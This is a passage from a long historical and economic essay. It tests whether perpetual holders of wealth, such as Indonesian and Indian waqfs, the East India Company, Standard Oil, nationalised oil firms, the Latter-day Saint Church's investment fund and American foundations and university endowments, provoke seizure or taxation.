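The gifts also seem to have changed Indonesian politics. Suharto, who replaced Sukarno and ruled until 1998, suppressed Islamist parties, but the schools had their own land and kept teaching. In the free elections from 1999 to 2014, each additional 100 farms at risk added about 4.4 percentage points to the Islamist parties' share of the vote, which averaged 15%. Districts with more farms at risk also adopted more local laws based on sharia, although people there were no more devout in their private lives. Visible wealth attracted supporters and politicians in these districts, rather than the enemies that the self-limiting claim predicts.

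A protected legal form can evidently defeat a seizure, at least where the law recognises the protection. But owners who gave their land to a waqf still lost it, even though the waqf protected the land from seizure. After a failed coup in September 1965, the army and its allies killed communists and suspected communists in huge numbers, and the land reform collapsed. The government had redistributed only 40% of its target in the crowded inner islands and 5% elsewhere. By the end of the decade, most of the owners whose land the government had taken had recovered it, but those who had given their land to a waqf could not.

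### India's Waqf (Amendment) Act

India's parliament passed the Waqf (Amendment) Act in April 2025, by 288 votes to 232 in the lower house and 128 to 95 in the upper. Its most important change was to abolish the "waqf by user" rule for the future and withdraw the rule's protection from unregistered properties. The Tribune's *Supreme Court verdict on pleas challenging Waqf Amendment Act on Monday* (2025) explains that this rule treated a property as a waqf if people had long used it as one, even without a deed. The change matters for old mosques and graveyards, whose founders may have left no documents.

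The act also let a government officer decide whether property claimed as a waqf stood on government land, and the property did not count as a waqf until the officer reported. It allowed only people who had practised Islam for at least five years to found a waqf, put non-Muslims on the boards that supervise waqfs, and required every waqf to register on a central website.

The two sides disagree about how much waqf land has grown. In 2024 the government said that waqf boards controlled 870,000 properties covering 940,000 acres, and supporters of the act often call the boards India's third-largest landowner, after the railways and the armed forces. In 2025 the government told the Supreme Court that waqf land had more than doubled since 2013, from about 1.8 million acres to 3.9 million. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, which opposes the act, replied that officials had only been entering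 old properties in a new database.

The government's own totals differ by a factor of four, so the claim of sudden growth looks weak. Even 3.9 million acres is only about half a percent of India. The boards supervise this land on behalf of hundreds of thousands of separate waqfs, many of them a single mosque or graveyard. Adding their land together makes these mostly small owners look like one very large landowner, so even a village graveyard shares the political risk that comes with the combined total. The government's database lists about 59,000 waqf properties that other people have encroached on.

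Kapil Sibal, a lawyer for the petitioners, told the court that the act was a way to "capture Waqf through a non-judicial process" (Shukla 2025, *Supreme Court reserves orders on challenges to Waqf Amendment Act 2025*). Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, said the act was meant to stop the misuse of public land, and that a waqf would keep possession until a tribunal had ruled. He also argued that waqf by user existed only by statute, and "what the legislature creates, it can also take away". Thouret had said much the same about the French Church in 1789. Mehta added that waqf was simply charity and not an essential part of Islam. If the courts accept that, waqfs lose the sacred status that Kuran thinks protected them.

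The act does not itself confiscate anything. It mainly adds regulation for a waqf that has a deed and is registered. But a 300-year-old mosque that has neither a deed nor a registration could lose everything if the state claims its land, much as undocumented waqfs could in Egypt after 1517.

On 15 September 2025 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the whole act but blocked parts of it. *Supreme Court declined to stay the Waqf Act in entirety* (Ojha and Mathur, 2025) reports that the judges held that letting an official decide citizens' property rights would violate the separation of powers. They also suspended the five-year rule until the states work out how to apply it, and limited non-Muslims to four of the 20 or so members of the national council and three of the 11 on each state board. *Supreme Court refuses to stay Waqf Amendment Act but suspends some key provisions* (Hindustan Times,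 2025) reports that compulsory registration stands, and that properties whose managers miss the deadline risk being treated as disputed.

The court has not yet decided whether the act is constitutional. Business Standard's *SC defers pleas challenging Waqf Amendment Act validity to January 2027* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the court gave the parties until 31 December to complete their written arguments and set the hearing for 21 January 2027. The interim order bars anyone from creating new third-party rights in a disputed property until the tribunals and high courts have ruled on it, so the government cannot yet sell such land to buyers who would then defend the taking.

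## Corporations: the East India Company, Standard Oil and the oil nationalisations

A business corporation can outlive its founders, as a monastery can, but two things should make people resent it less. Its property can be sold, so its land hasn't left the market for ever. Much of its profit also goes to mortal shareholders as dividends instead of compounding inside the company. Governments have still ended rich companies. Shareholders did well when Britain wound up the East India Company and when the United States broke up Standard Oil, but the foreign oil companies nationalised in the 1970s fared much worse.

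### How Parliament took over the East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The monopoly needed renewing, and the Company paid for renewals by lending money to the state. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival in return for a loan of £2 million. The two companies later merged, and by 1744 they had lent the government £4.2 million. In these years the Company's wealth mainly bought it protection.

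In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, which had more than 20 million people. Its officials came home with fortunes and bought country estates and seats in Parliament. The British loathed them and called them nabobs. In 1767 the government made the Company pay it £400,000 a year. This episode fits the self-limiting claim better than any other in the Company's history, because a sudden and very visible gain led to a levy within two years.

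Parliament next intervened when the Company was nearly bankrupt. Famine had killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769–70, military costs had risen, and a banking crisis in 1772 cut off the Company's credit. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, and in return limited its dividend and made it reduce its debts. That year's Regulating Act put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their letters about revenue and government.

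In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand the whole Company to commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents suspected him of wanting the Company's well-paid jobs for his friends. They also called the bill an attack on chartered property, which alarmed other chartered bodies. George III let the Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy, and they rejected it. William Pitt's gentler act of 1784 left the Company its trade and its right to appoint officials, but had a government Board of Control supervise its rule of India.

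Parliament then took away the trade. In 1813, after ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow had campaigned for it, Parliament opened commerce with India to other British merchants and left the Company a monopoly only on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 it ended that monopoly too and told the Company to stop trading. The Company went on governing India for the Crown. In 1857 soldiers of its Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. The next year Parliament took the government of India from the Company as well. The preamble of *An Act for the better Government of India* states that the Company already held its territories and property "in trust for Her Majesty".

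Resentment of growing wealth cannot explain the takeover of the Company in 1858. By then it had not traded for over twenty years and its dividend was fixed by law, so its shareholders could not have grown richer from India however it governed. Misrule and the rebellion are enough to explain the takeover. The merchants did envy the Company's profits in 1813, but they wanted to compete for them, and opening the market satisfied them without any seizure of the Company's property.

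### Forty years' notice for the shareholders

The act of 1833 guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, and Indian taxpayers had to fund the dividend. Parliament could buy the shareholders out from April 1874 at £200 for each £100 of stock, and £2 million of the Company's commercial assets went into a fund to secure that payment. At an interest rate of 4%, forty years of dividends and the final £200 were worth about £250 in 1834 for each £100 of stock.

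Parliament kept to the bargain. Hansard records that on 26 March 1873 the Commons resolved to redeem the dividend on or after 30 April 1874, as the old act had authorised. UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* followed in May and provided for the Company's dissolution. That December an official notice in The Gazette offered shareholders £200 of Indian government stock paying 4%, or £220 of annuities paying 3%, for every £100 they held. Shareholders who chose the 4% stock had their annual income per £100 held reduced from £10.50 to £8, which was disappointing but hardly expropriation. Indian taxpayers, who had no vote on the arrangement, had paid the dividends for forty years.

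### The break-up of Standard Oil

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil. It was efficient, but it also got secret discounts from the railways, which in some cases paid it part of what they charged its rivals. These rivals were the first to organise against it. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the business, so they moved control to New Jersey, where the law was more favourable. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oilman, published a long and damaging history of the company between 1902 and 1904.

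The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. The company's size and visibility clearly helped to unite people against it, as the self-limiting claim predicts. But the backlash came late, as new oilfields and competitors had already reduced Standard's share of refining to around 65% by 1911. The Court also objected to how the company had gained and kept its monopoly, not to its owners' wealth.

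The parent company had to hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Rockefeller had about a quarter of the stock, so he ended up with about a quarter of each of the 34 separate companies. The share price of one successor, Standard Oil of New York, rose from about $260 to $580 in the first ten months of 1912. By the usual estimates, Rockefeller's fortune roughly tripled to $900 million within two years of the judgment.

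The break-up probably accounts for only part of this. Standard had told investors very little about its subsidiaries, and many now discovered what those subsidiaries were worth. Cars were also creating a huge demand for petrol, which would have enriched an undivided Standard too. The government had dissolved the company without taking its wealth. The one serious attempt to take the money, a $29 million fine that a judge imposed on the Indiana subsidiary in 1907, failed on appeal. The two largest successors became Exxon and Mobil, and the government let them merge in 1999.

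### The obsolescing bargain

American courts protected Rockefeller's shares, but his successors had no such protection for their wells abroad. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained why a foreign investor's position tends to worsen just as the investment succeeds, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain.

Suppose a company must spend $100 million to learn whether a field contains oil, and the odds of finding it are even. A good field will bring in $100 million a year for twenty years and cost $40 million a year to run, leaving a profit of $60 million a year. The government has no engineers and no money to risk, so it offers to take only half the profit. The company accepts because its $30 million a year from a successful field will also pay for a dry hole elsewhere.

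Five years later the oil is flowing. The company has sunk its $100 million in wells and pipes that it cannot take home, so it would rather stay for a small profit than leave with nothing. Local engineers have learned much of the job. The dry hole was in another country, so voters see only a foreign firm that earns back nearly a third of its investment every year. The government can now break the agreement, and what it gains depends on how well it can run the field and on the price of oil.

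| Government's choice | Its yearly income at the normal price | If the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 50% tax | $30 million | $80 million |
| Seize the field and run it as well as the company did | $60 million | $160 million |
| Seize it and lose 40% of the profit | $36 million | $96 million |

Suppose also that embargoes and lost investment would cost the government $10 million a year. A government that runs oilfields badly should then leave the company alone at the normal price, since seizing the field would bring in $26 million instead of $30 million. At the doubled price it should seize the field, since that would bring in $86 million instead of $80 million.

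Raising the tax to 80% would bring the government $48 million at the normal price without its having to run the company, but the company couldn't rely on the rate staying there. VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, in which the economists Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin summarise their own research, explains that the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so no court can hold it to a promise to stop at 80%. The company's only real protection is the government's wish for efficient production in future, along with whatever checks and balances make it think that far ahead. When the price is very high, the immediate gain from seizing the company outweighs the future benefits of leaving it alone.

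In *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, Stroebel and van Benthem examined 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries. They argue that even the best possible contract will sometimes end in expropriation if the company doesn't know how much the government would lose by seizing its assets. To prevent every seizure, the company would have to offer terms generous enough to deter the government with the least to lose, and that would be too expensive.

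### When governments took the oil

For decades the oil companies had more power than the producing countries. According to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981), the companies alone decided how much oil to pump in the Persian Gulf and set its official price, and sometimes they largely determined their own tax rate. In 1951 Iran became the first Middle Eastern producer to attempt nationalisation, when Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh took over the British company that later became BP. Britain organised an embargo, and Iran could hardly sell any oil. In 1953 American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Mossadegh. By the end of 1954 a group of Western companies was running the fields again.

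Twenty years later the same move worked almost everywhere. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 1979. He treated the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year as a single act, so a government that seized forty banks at once committed one act. The count peaked at 83 acts in 1975. An extension of his data to 1985 has 598 acts in 79 countries. Of these, 28 governments committed 374, about 13 each, while more than 270 other governments averaged less than one. Expropriation evidently depended a great deal on which government was in power, as it had on which emperor ruled in China.

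Guriev and his co-authors studied 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and they almost stopped when it became cheap. The final article, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), extends the period to 2006 and again finds that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The VoxEU summary adds that this holds within a single country over time, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries such as Norway and Libya.

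In *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, Mahdavi (2014) studied 62 oil producers from 1945 to 2005 and estimated the chance that a country would nationalise in a given year.

| Change | Estimated yearly chance of nationalisation |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from its trend to three standard deviations above it | From about 1% to 4% |
| Full autocracy becomes full democracy | From 3% to less than 1% |
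| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | From 1% to just under 5% |

After the oil shock of 1973, his estimate for Gabon rose from 9% to 34%, and for Qatar from 35% to 62%. Even for the United States, which has never nationalised its oil, the estimate reached 10% in 1974.

These figures don't measure confiscation exactly. Mahdavi counts a nationalisation whenever a state sets up an oil company in which it holds a majority stake, so the list includes Canada, which founded Petro-Canada in 1975. It also includes Saudi Arabia, although it bought out its American partners in stages and paid them. Joining OPEC is partly a sign that a government already wanted more control, so membership may not have raised the risk much.

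Mahdavi also finds that governments were more likely to nationalise the year after others had done so. He thinks the first to act showed the rest that they could escape embargoes like those imposed on Mexico after 1938 and Iran after 1951. Iran's nationalisation fits his estimates poorly, because oil was cheap in 1951 and its prime minister faced more constraints than most autocrats. He attributes it to Britain having taken more of the profit than Iran did. Saudi Arabia and the United States had split their profits almost equally, and the Saudis waited until 1974 to nationalise.

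A rise in the oil price enriches a company overnight without any saving or expansion. The oil seizures therefore followed high current profits, and we can learn little from them about a fortune that grows by two percentage points a year. Unlike France and Spain, the oil states also acted when their revenues were rising.

### Why expropriation faded, and whether it has returned

By the end of the 1970s Kobrin's count had fallen below 20 acts a year, and in most years of the 1980s it was only a handful. One reason is that governments had already taken the most tempting assets. The price of oil then collapsed, and the debt crisis of 1982 left many governments dependent on foreign lenders they could not risk frightening. Governments had also become better at taxing and regulating foreign firms, which raised money with less trouble than seizing them. Minor (1994) confirmed the decline for 1980–92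 and concluded that expropriation was unlikely to return soon, since many developing countries now protected foreign investors by law and were selling state companies.

He was right for about a decade. The economist Christopher Hajzler extended the counts to 2006 and found that expropriations had been rising again since the mid-1990s, though they were still much rarer than in the 1970s. Mining and oil were again the most exposed sectors, and the expropriations followed mineral prices in their timing. In December 2006 Shell had to sell control of the Sakhalin-2 field to Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, after an environmental agency threatened its licence. In 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned projects in Venezuela worth billions of dollars.

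But the boom affected countries differently. *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”* reports that Bolivia and Venezuela partly nationalised their oil, while Brazil, Colombia and Peru mostly strengthened private producers' rights. It also finds that expropriation became more likely after a period of successful investment, as Vernon would have expected. Mahdavi's estimate of the risk in Bolivia rose from 0.2% in 2005 to 4.8% in 2006, the year it nationalised. Even after this 24-fold increase, a company that saw the risk would probably have stayed.

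More recent cases fit this pattern, but the counts described here end in 2006, so they can't show whether the overall rate has changed. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia took ExxonMobil's 30% stake in another Sakhalin field. In 2025 Niger's military rulers nationalised a uranium mine run by the French company Orano, and Burkina Faso's took over several gold mines. In Mali, also under military rule, a court put Barrick's huge gold mine under a state-appointed administrator until the company settled in November. Gold was at record prices that year. All these governments faced few checks at home, but war and hostility to the West would have given them a motive even if minerals had been cheap.

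### An asset that works without its owner

Standard Oil had immobile refineries and enormous profits, like the oil companies in Venezuela, but it also had access to an independent court, and its owners were citizens of the country that wanted to discipline it. The East India Company's shareholders could also lobby Parliament, and some sat in it. A foreign company lacks these advantages, and its enemies in the host country can easily find allies. Decker and Bucheli argue that the kind of alliance behind an expropriation depends on how old and legitimate the state is, how strong its unions are and how much political influence local businesses have.

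The oil seizures lasted because oil money paid for the government and the state companies' managers and workers had jobs to defend. The states did not need to sell the wells to private buyers, as Henry VIII had sold abbey land. By 2012, according to Mahdavi, national oil companies controlled between 73% and 95% of the world's reserves.

A state profits from seizing an asset only if the asset keeps making money. If the state already collects a share *t* of the profit in tax, and a share *s* of the profit survives the owner's departure, the state gains when *s* is larger than *t*. Oil is harder to seize profitably than farmland, where a tenant will grow wheat for any landlord. In 1951 Iran had the wells and the refinery but could not sell what they produced, because the big Western companies controlled most of the world's tankers and customers.

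*Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014) measures oil output per worker, relative to the United States, in the five years before and after each of four expropriations.

| Country | Year of expropriation | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1967 | 37.8 | 26.6 | 30% |
| Colombia | 1974 | 194.4 | 77.5 | 60% |
| Peru | 1985 | 158.5 | 74.5 | 53% |
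| Venezuela | 1975 | 130.9 | 86.4 | 34% |

*Relative productivity in the year of expropriation = 100.*

She thinks the loss of skilled foreigners was an important cause. Foreigners made up 98% of the managers and engineers in Algeria's oil industry in 1962, but only 28% by 1971. The new state companies also hired a great many people, which lowers output per worker even if the wells produce as much as before. That part of the fall is less alarming, since a government may well want the jobs. Algeria's figures are odd, because both averages are far below the level in the year of the takeover.

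Venezuela's losses began long before it took over the industry. The companies could see nationalisation coming from the late 1950s, when the government decided to grant no more concessions, so they cut exploration and staff and pumped more from their existing wells. In Çakır Melek's model, nationalisation reduced the industry's profits by 65% between 1961 and 1980. Venezuela had been collecting at least half of the profit in tax, so if the model is right, it would have been richer if it had left the companies in place. She also finds that a sudden seizure would have done more damage at first but less in the long run, because the companies would have kept looking for oil until the end. A government that plans to nationalise may therefore have reason to give owners no warning.

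The record doesn't show that a company is safe from seizure just because nobody else can run its business. A firm that only an AI system could operate would be the extreme case. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* tested whether governments chose their targets by weighing the national costs and benefits, which would depend on each firm's technology, and found no support for this. The government's own political interest explained the pattern better. A ruler who needs a popular cause now may seize a business he cannot run and leave his successors to deal with the lost output.

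## The Latter-day Saint Church and American foundations: from seizure to taxation

In 1887 Congress dissolved the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints as a corporation and ordered the seizure of much of its property. Within ten years Congress had returned what was left of the property. The Church later built one of the largest known private investment portfolios and concealed its size for about two decades because it feared the reaction. Congress has treated other rich American charities more mildly, requiring foundations to give away a minimum amount each year and taxing the investment income of the richest universities.

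### A limit of $50,000

The Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, began settling in Utah in 1847, after mobs drove them out of Missouri and Illinois. In 1851 the provisional government they set up there chartered their Church as a corporation with perpetual succession and tax-free property, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *The Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1890). The Church taught polygamy, and many of its leaders had several wives.

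On 1 July 1862 Congress made polygamy a crime in the territories, which were not yet states. The same act barred any religious or charitable corporation in a territory from holding real estate worth more than $50,000. The government could take the excess, but not land that a church already lawfully owned. This mortmain law was milder than Edward I's total ban, and for 25 years it had little effect. According to the University of Utah's *Response to Anti-Polygamy Legislation*, Abraham Lincoln had neither the funds nor the will to enforce it during the Civil War.

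By early 1887 the Church had about $2 million in real estate and $1 million in other property, according to the government's lawyers. That February Congress passed the Edmunds–Tucker Act, which dissolved the Church's corporation and required the attorney general to sue for the land above the limit, with the proceeds going to public schools in Utah. The Church could keep its places of worship, parsonages and burial grounds.

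President Grover Cleveland neither signed nor vetoed the bill. While it was before him, the Church's trustee, John Taylor, transferred its money, shares and bonds to other church corporations. The courts treated the transfer as void because it was an obvious evasion.

In November a court appointed a receiver to hold the property. He took over a farm, some coal land, shares in a gas company and a telegraph company, $237,666.15 in cash and 30,158 sheep, worth about $750,000 in all. Even with the Temple Block in Salt Lake City, valued at $500,000, the total was well under half of what the government had claimed. The Church said it had sold its other land before the act took effect. Either the lawyers had exaggerated, or selling early protected far more than the last-minute transfer did.

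### Why a church was easier to strip than a company

In May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld the act, six to three. Justice Joseph Bradley reasoned that Congress governed the territories directly, so it could repeal any charter that a territory had granted. He then had to explain who owned the dissolved corporation's property. When a business dissolves, its shareholders receive whatever remains after its debts are paid. A church has no shareholders, and nobody could trace and repay the thousands of small gifts that members had made over several decades. The property therefore passed to the government, which had to use it for a lawful purpose as close as possible to the original one.

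Bradley went further and wrote that a gift to charity becomes "in a measure public property". Thouret had told the French Assembly much the same thing in 1789. The Church had no shareholders, which also helps explain why it did much worse than the East India Company, whose shareholders Parliament had bought out.

Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented. He accepted that Congress could punish polygamy, but Citizendium's *Mormon Church v. United States* quotes him denying that this allowed it to confiscate the property of people or corporations for their crimes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* describes the 1887 act as a law that people now consider a violation of religious freedom.

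Bradley did mention the Church's wealth, describing an organisation "wielding by its resources an immense power in the Territory of Utah" and using that power to defy Congress. But he was far angrier about polygamy, which he compared to human sacrifice, and the next few years suggest that polygamy mattered more to Congress too.

In September 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to stop entering into marriages that the law forbade. In October 1893 Congress gave back the Church's money and personal property, on the ground that the Church had abandoned polygamy (*Private Acts of the Fifty-Third Congress of the United States*). The Church could spend this on its debts, its poor, its children's education and its places of worship, as long as nobody used those buildings to teach that polygamy was right. Congress returned the land in 1896, the year Utah became a state.

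Congress returned the property once the Church changed its marriage rules, which it would not have done if it had mainly wanted to make the Church poorer. Returning it was also easy because the receiver still held it. Congress did not have to evict new owners, whereas Mary I would have had to in England. The $50,000 limit applied only in territories, so once Utah became a state, the Church could accumulate as much land as it liked.

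### Thirteen companies with nothing to do

The Church came out of these years deep in debt. From 1899 its leaders pressed members to pay tithing, a tenth of their income, and by 1907 the Church had paid off the debt. It stopped publishing detailed accounts in 1959. In 1997 it set up a non-profit company, Ensign Peak Advisors, to invest its reserves, then about $7 billion.

An American investment manager with more than $100 million in listed shares must report them every quarter on the public Form 13F. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, found that Ensign Peak had evaded this rule for more than twenty years. The motive, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023), was the Church's concern that filing under Ensign Peak's name "would lead to negative consequences in light of the size of the Church's portfolio".

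In 2001 the Church therefore created a separate company to file the forms. It had an address in Glendale, California, but did no business there. In 2005 the Church realised that outsiders might trace this company to it, because a public directory listed the person who signed the forms as a Church employee. Ensign Peak replaced the company with another in Delaware. By 2011 the portfolio was so large that even this company's filings might attract attention, so Ensign Peak created five more companies like it and divided the shares among them on paper. It added six more after an outsider appeared to connect the companies in 2015, bringing the total to thirteen, including the one in Glendale.

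Ensign Peak chose signers who had common names and little presence on social media, and it showed them only the signature page of the forms. Each copy had a telephone number that went straight to voicemail. A senior manager told one of the signers to report any message from a regulator and delete the rest. The Church's own auditors warned in 2014 and 2017 that the SEC might object.

In May 2018 a website linked the companies to the Church, partly through the registration of their internet addresses, and reported combined holdings of about $32 billion. Two of the signers then resigned. Ensign Peak first filed under its own name in February 2020, disclosing $37.8 billion in shares. That figure covered only securities that must be reported on Form 13F. A former employee had alleged in 2019 that the whole fund was worth about $100 billion.

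Ensign Peak agreed to pay a $4 million penalty and the Church $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. At a return of 7% a year, $37.8 billion earns $5 million in about 17 hours. In *Church Issues Statement on SEC Settlement* (2023), the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints said it had relied on lawyers' advice while trying to keep the portfolio private, and that it regretted mistakes. It also said it believed the separate companies had together reported every security they were required to report.

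This is direct evidence that a perpetual holder expected a bad reaction if people learned how large it had grown. The 2011 decision is especially strong evidence because growth alone prompted it. But the SEC does not say whose reaction the Church feared. Roger Clarke, who ran Ensign Peak, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020 that he thought Church leaders worried that members would tithe less if they knew about the fund. In that case, the leaders feared losing gifts, which would slow the fund's growth without any seizure. Donors sued the Church in October 2023, claiming that it had misled them about how it used their money. The government imposed penalties for the false forms but did not confiscate the fund.

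Concealment on this scale also makes the historical record harder to interpret, because a count of rich institutions that kept their property will miss any that hid it successfully.

### Congress refuses Rockefeller a charter

John D. Rockefeller wanted to put part of his oil fortune into a foundation, an endowment that gives money to good causes. In March 1910 a senator introduced a bill to charter it. The government was then suing to break up Standard Oil, and the attorney general, George Wickersham, advised President Taft to oppose the bill.

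To win a federal charter, Rockefeller's advisers offered to limit the foundation's property to $100 million, have it spend its income instead of adding it to the principal, and let a group of senior federal officials and university presidents veto its choice of trustees. The House of Representatives passed the amended bill in early 1913, but the Senate never did. That May, New York State chartered the Rockefeller Foundation without any of these limits, and Rockefeller soon gave it $100 million. The failed bill would have limited the foundation's growth more tightly than anything Congress has imposed on foundations since.

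The suspicion grew after April 1914, when Colorado militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow. About twenty people died, including eleven children. The Rockefellers controlled the coal company, and soon afterwards their foundation hired an expert to study labour relations. Frank Walsh, who chaired a federal commission on industrial relations, publicly questioned Rockefeller and his son about it. In 1915 the commission's staff recommended requiring large foundations with broad purposes to have a federal charter that would limit their funds and stop them from compounding unspent income. The commissioners disagreed among themselves, and Congress did nothing.

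The reaction to Rockefeller's foundation therefore came before it had grown. People distrusted it because of where its money came from and who controlled it.

### The act of 1969 and the 40-year limit

Congressman Wright Patman of Texas spent much of the 1960s investigating foundations, which some rich families were using to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. The Ford Foundation, then the largest, made more enemies by paying for voter registration in Cleveland and giving grants to former aides of the murdered senator Robert Kennedy.

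The Tax Reform Act of 1969 put a 4% tax on foundations' investment income, restricted their dealings with their donors, and required them to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year. Waleson's *Beyond Five Percent* gives the initial payout rate as 6%, which Congress cut to 5% in 1976.

The Senate's finance committee had wanted to go much further and end each foundation's tax exemption after 40 years. A foundation that had not given its money away by then would have paid tax like an ordinary business, which would have given foundations something close to a natural lifespan. Supporters of foundations argued that the limit would destroy useful institutions, and the full Senate removed it by a wide margin.

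Congress has since relaxed the other rules too. A foundation whose interest and dividends exceeded the minimum payout originally had to distribute all of them, but Congress dropped this requirement in 1981. It has also reduced the tax on investment income in stages, to 1.39%.

Most American foundations pay out about 5% a year, as Waleson reports, and they can count administrative costs towards that figure. The payout rule stops a foundation from hoarding everything it earns, but foundation managers generally believe that an endowment can pay out at this rate and keep its purchasing power forever.

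Some founders have limited how long their foundations will last, though they are still exceptions. The Whitaker Foundation decided in 1991 to spend everything within 15 years, and it put more than $800 million into biomedical engineering before it closed in 2006. The Gates Foundation had planned to close 50 years after the death of its last founding trustee, but in 2025 it moved the date up to 2045.

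### The tax on university endowments

University endowments have no minimum payout. Tait reports in *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments* that colleges typically spend about 5.5% a year of an endowment's average value over the previous three years. Donors can restrict a gift forever, because the law that limits how long private owners can tie up property does not apply to charitable gifts. At Harvard, Yale and Stanford, only 20% to 25% of endowment funds or income is unrestricted. The richest 1% of American four-year colleges hold 54% of endowment wealth.

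Congress first taxed these endowments in 2017, at 1.4% of net investment income. The tax applied to private colleges with at least 500 tuition-paying students and $500,000 in investments per student. In July 2025 Congress raised the rates for the richest colleges, starting with tax years that begin in 2026.

| Endowment per student | Rate under the 2017 law | Rate under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
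| Under $500,000 | None | None |
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 1.4% | 4% |
| Over $2 million | 1.4% | 8% |

The new rates rise with wealth per student, as the self-limiting claim predicts. But Congress also raised the minimum number of tuition-paying students from 500 to 3,000. This exempted Amherst and Caltech, which are richer per student than many universities that still pay. Reformation England and 19th-century Spain did not spare small holders in this way.

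The sharp steps between rates create an odd incentive to admit more students. Suppose a university has $20.4 billion and 10,000 students, or $2.04 million per student. If its taxable return is 8%, it owes about $131 million at the top rate. Admitting 200 more students would lower its wealth per student to exactly $2 million and halve its tax. That saves about $326,000 a year for each extra student, far more than it would cost to teach them.

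Congress's forecasters expected the increase to raise less than $1 billion over ten years, a negligible sum for the federal government, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for it. Republicans had been attacking elite universities over their politics and their handling of campus protests, and the Trump administration was cancelling their research grants. As with the Latter-day Saints, hostility had a good deal to do with the timing, while wealth determined which universities paid most.

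### Does the top rate stop a large endowment growing?

Suppose a university has a $40 billion endowment that earns 9% a year, or $3.6 billion, all of it taxable. The university spends 5.5% of the endowment, or $2.2 billion. At the top rate of 8%, it pays $288 million in tax, which leaves $1.1 billion to add to the endowment. The tax reduces the endowment's growth from 3.5% a year to 2.8%.

In general, the endowment grows at the rate *g* = *r*(1 − *t*) − *s*, where *r* is the return, *t* the tax rate and *s* the share of the endowment the university spends. Growth stops when *t* equals 1 − *s*/*r*, which is 39% in this example. The table applies the formula to several sets of rules, with the same 9% return and no new gifts.

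| Holder | Spends each year | Tax on income | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation under the initial 1969 rates | 6% | 4% | 2.6% | 27 |
| Foundation today | 5% | 1.39% | 3.9% | 18 |
| University before 2017 | 5.5% | None | 3.5% | 20 |
| University at the current top rate | 5.5% | 8% | 2.8% | 25 |
| University at 21%, which the House proposed in 2025 | 5.5% | 21% | 1.6% | 43 |
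| Church fund that spends nothing | None | None | 9% | 8 |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year and the return is 9%, the endowment taxed at the top rate grows by only 0.3% a year in real terms, against 1% without the tax. With a 10% return, it would still grow by about 1.2% a year after tax and inflation.

A university could also undo the effect by cutting its spending from 5.5% to about 4.8% of the endowment. The endowment would then grow as fast as before, but students and researchers would bear the cost. New gifts equal to 0.7% of the endowment each year would also restore the growth. The real burden is probably lighter than in the example, because a university generally owes no tax on an investment's gains until it sells.

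The self-limiting claim depends on the endowment's share of the country's wealth. If the economy grows by 4.5% a year in dollars, this endowment's share was already shrinking before the tax. To keep its share steady, it needed new gifts worth 1% of its value each year, and at the top tax rate it needs 1.7%. The perpetual holder in the first section, by contrast, grew two percentage points faster than the economy. Removing that advantage would take a tax of about 22% on a 9% return, slightly more than the 21% the House proposed.

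### A gentler check, or too weak a one?

One could read this history as progress. On this reading, Congress no longer needs to seize a rich institution's property, because payout rules and taxes restrain it every year with much less damage. The Rockefeller Foundation's finances seem to support this view. Its first $100 million equalled roughly 0.25 percent of a year's national output. Today it has a little over $6 billion, or roughly 0.02 percent, so its share has fallen by more than 90 percent.

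But Congress did not cause most of this. The trustees chose to spend heavily for more than half a century before any payout rule existed, and the foundation would probably have lost ground even without the act of 1969.

*Pay It Forward?* (Galle, 2016) argues that the current rules are too weak and that the law could require a much higher payout. American foundations and similar bodies held about $1 trillion in investments at the time. Using more than 200,000 yearly observations of private foundations, Galle found that they earned about twice as much as studies funded by the industry's lobbyists had claimed and, with new gifts included, grew three times as fast. Because the growth figure includes new gifts, though, it is weaker evidence than it seems that any one older foundation is compounding.

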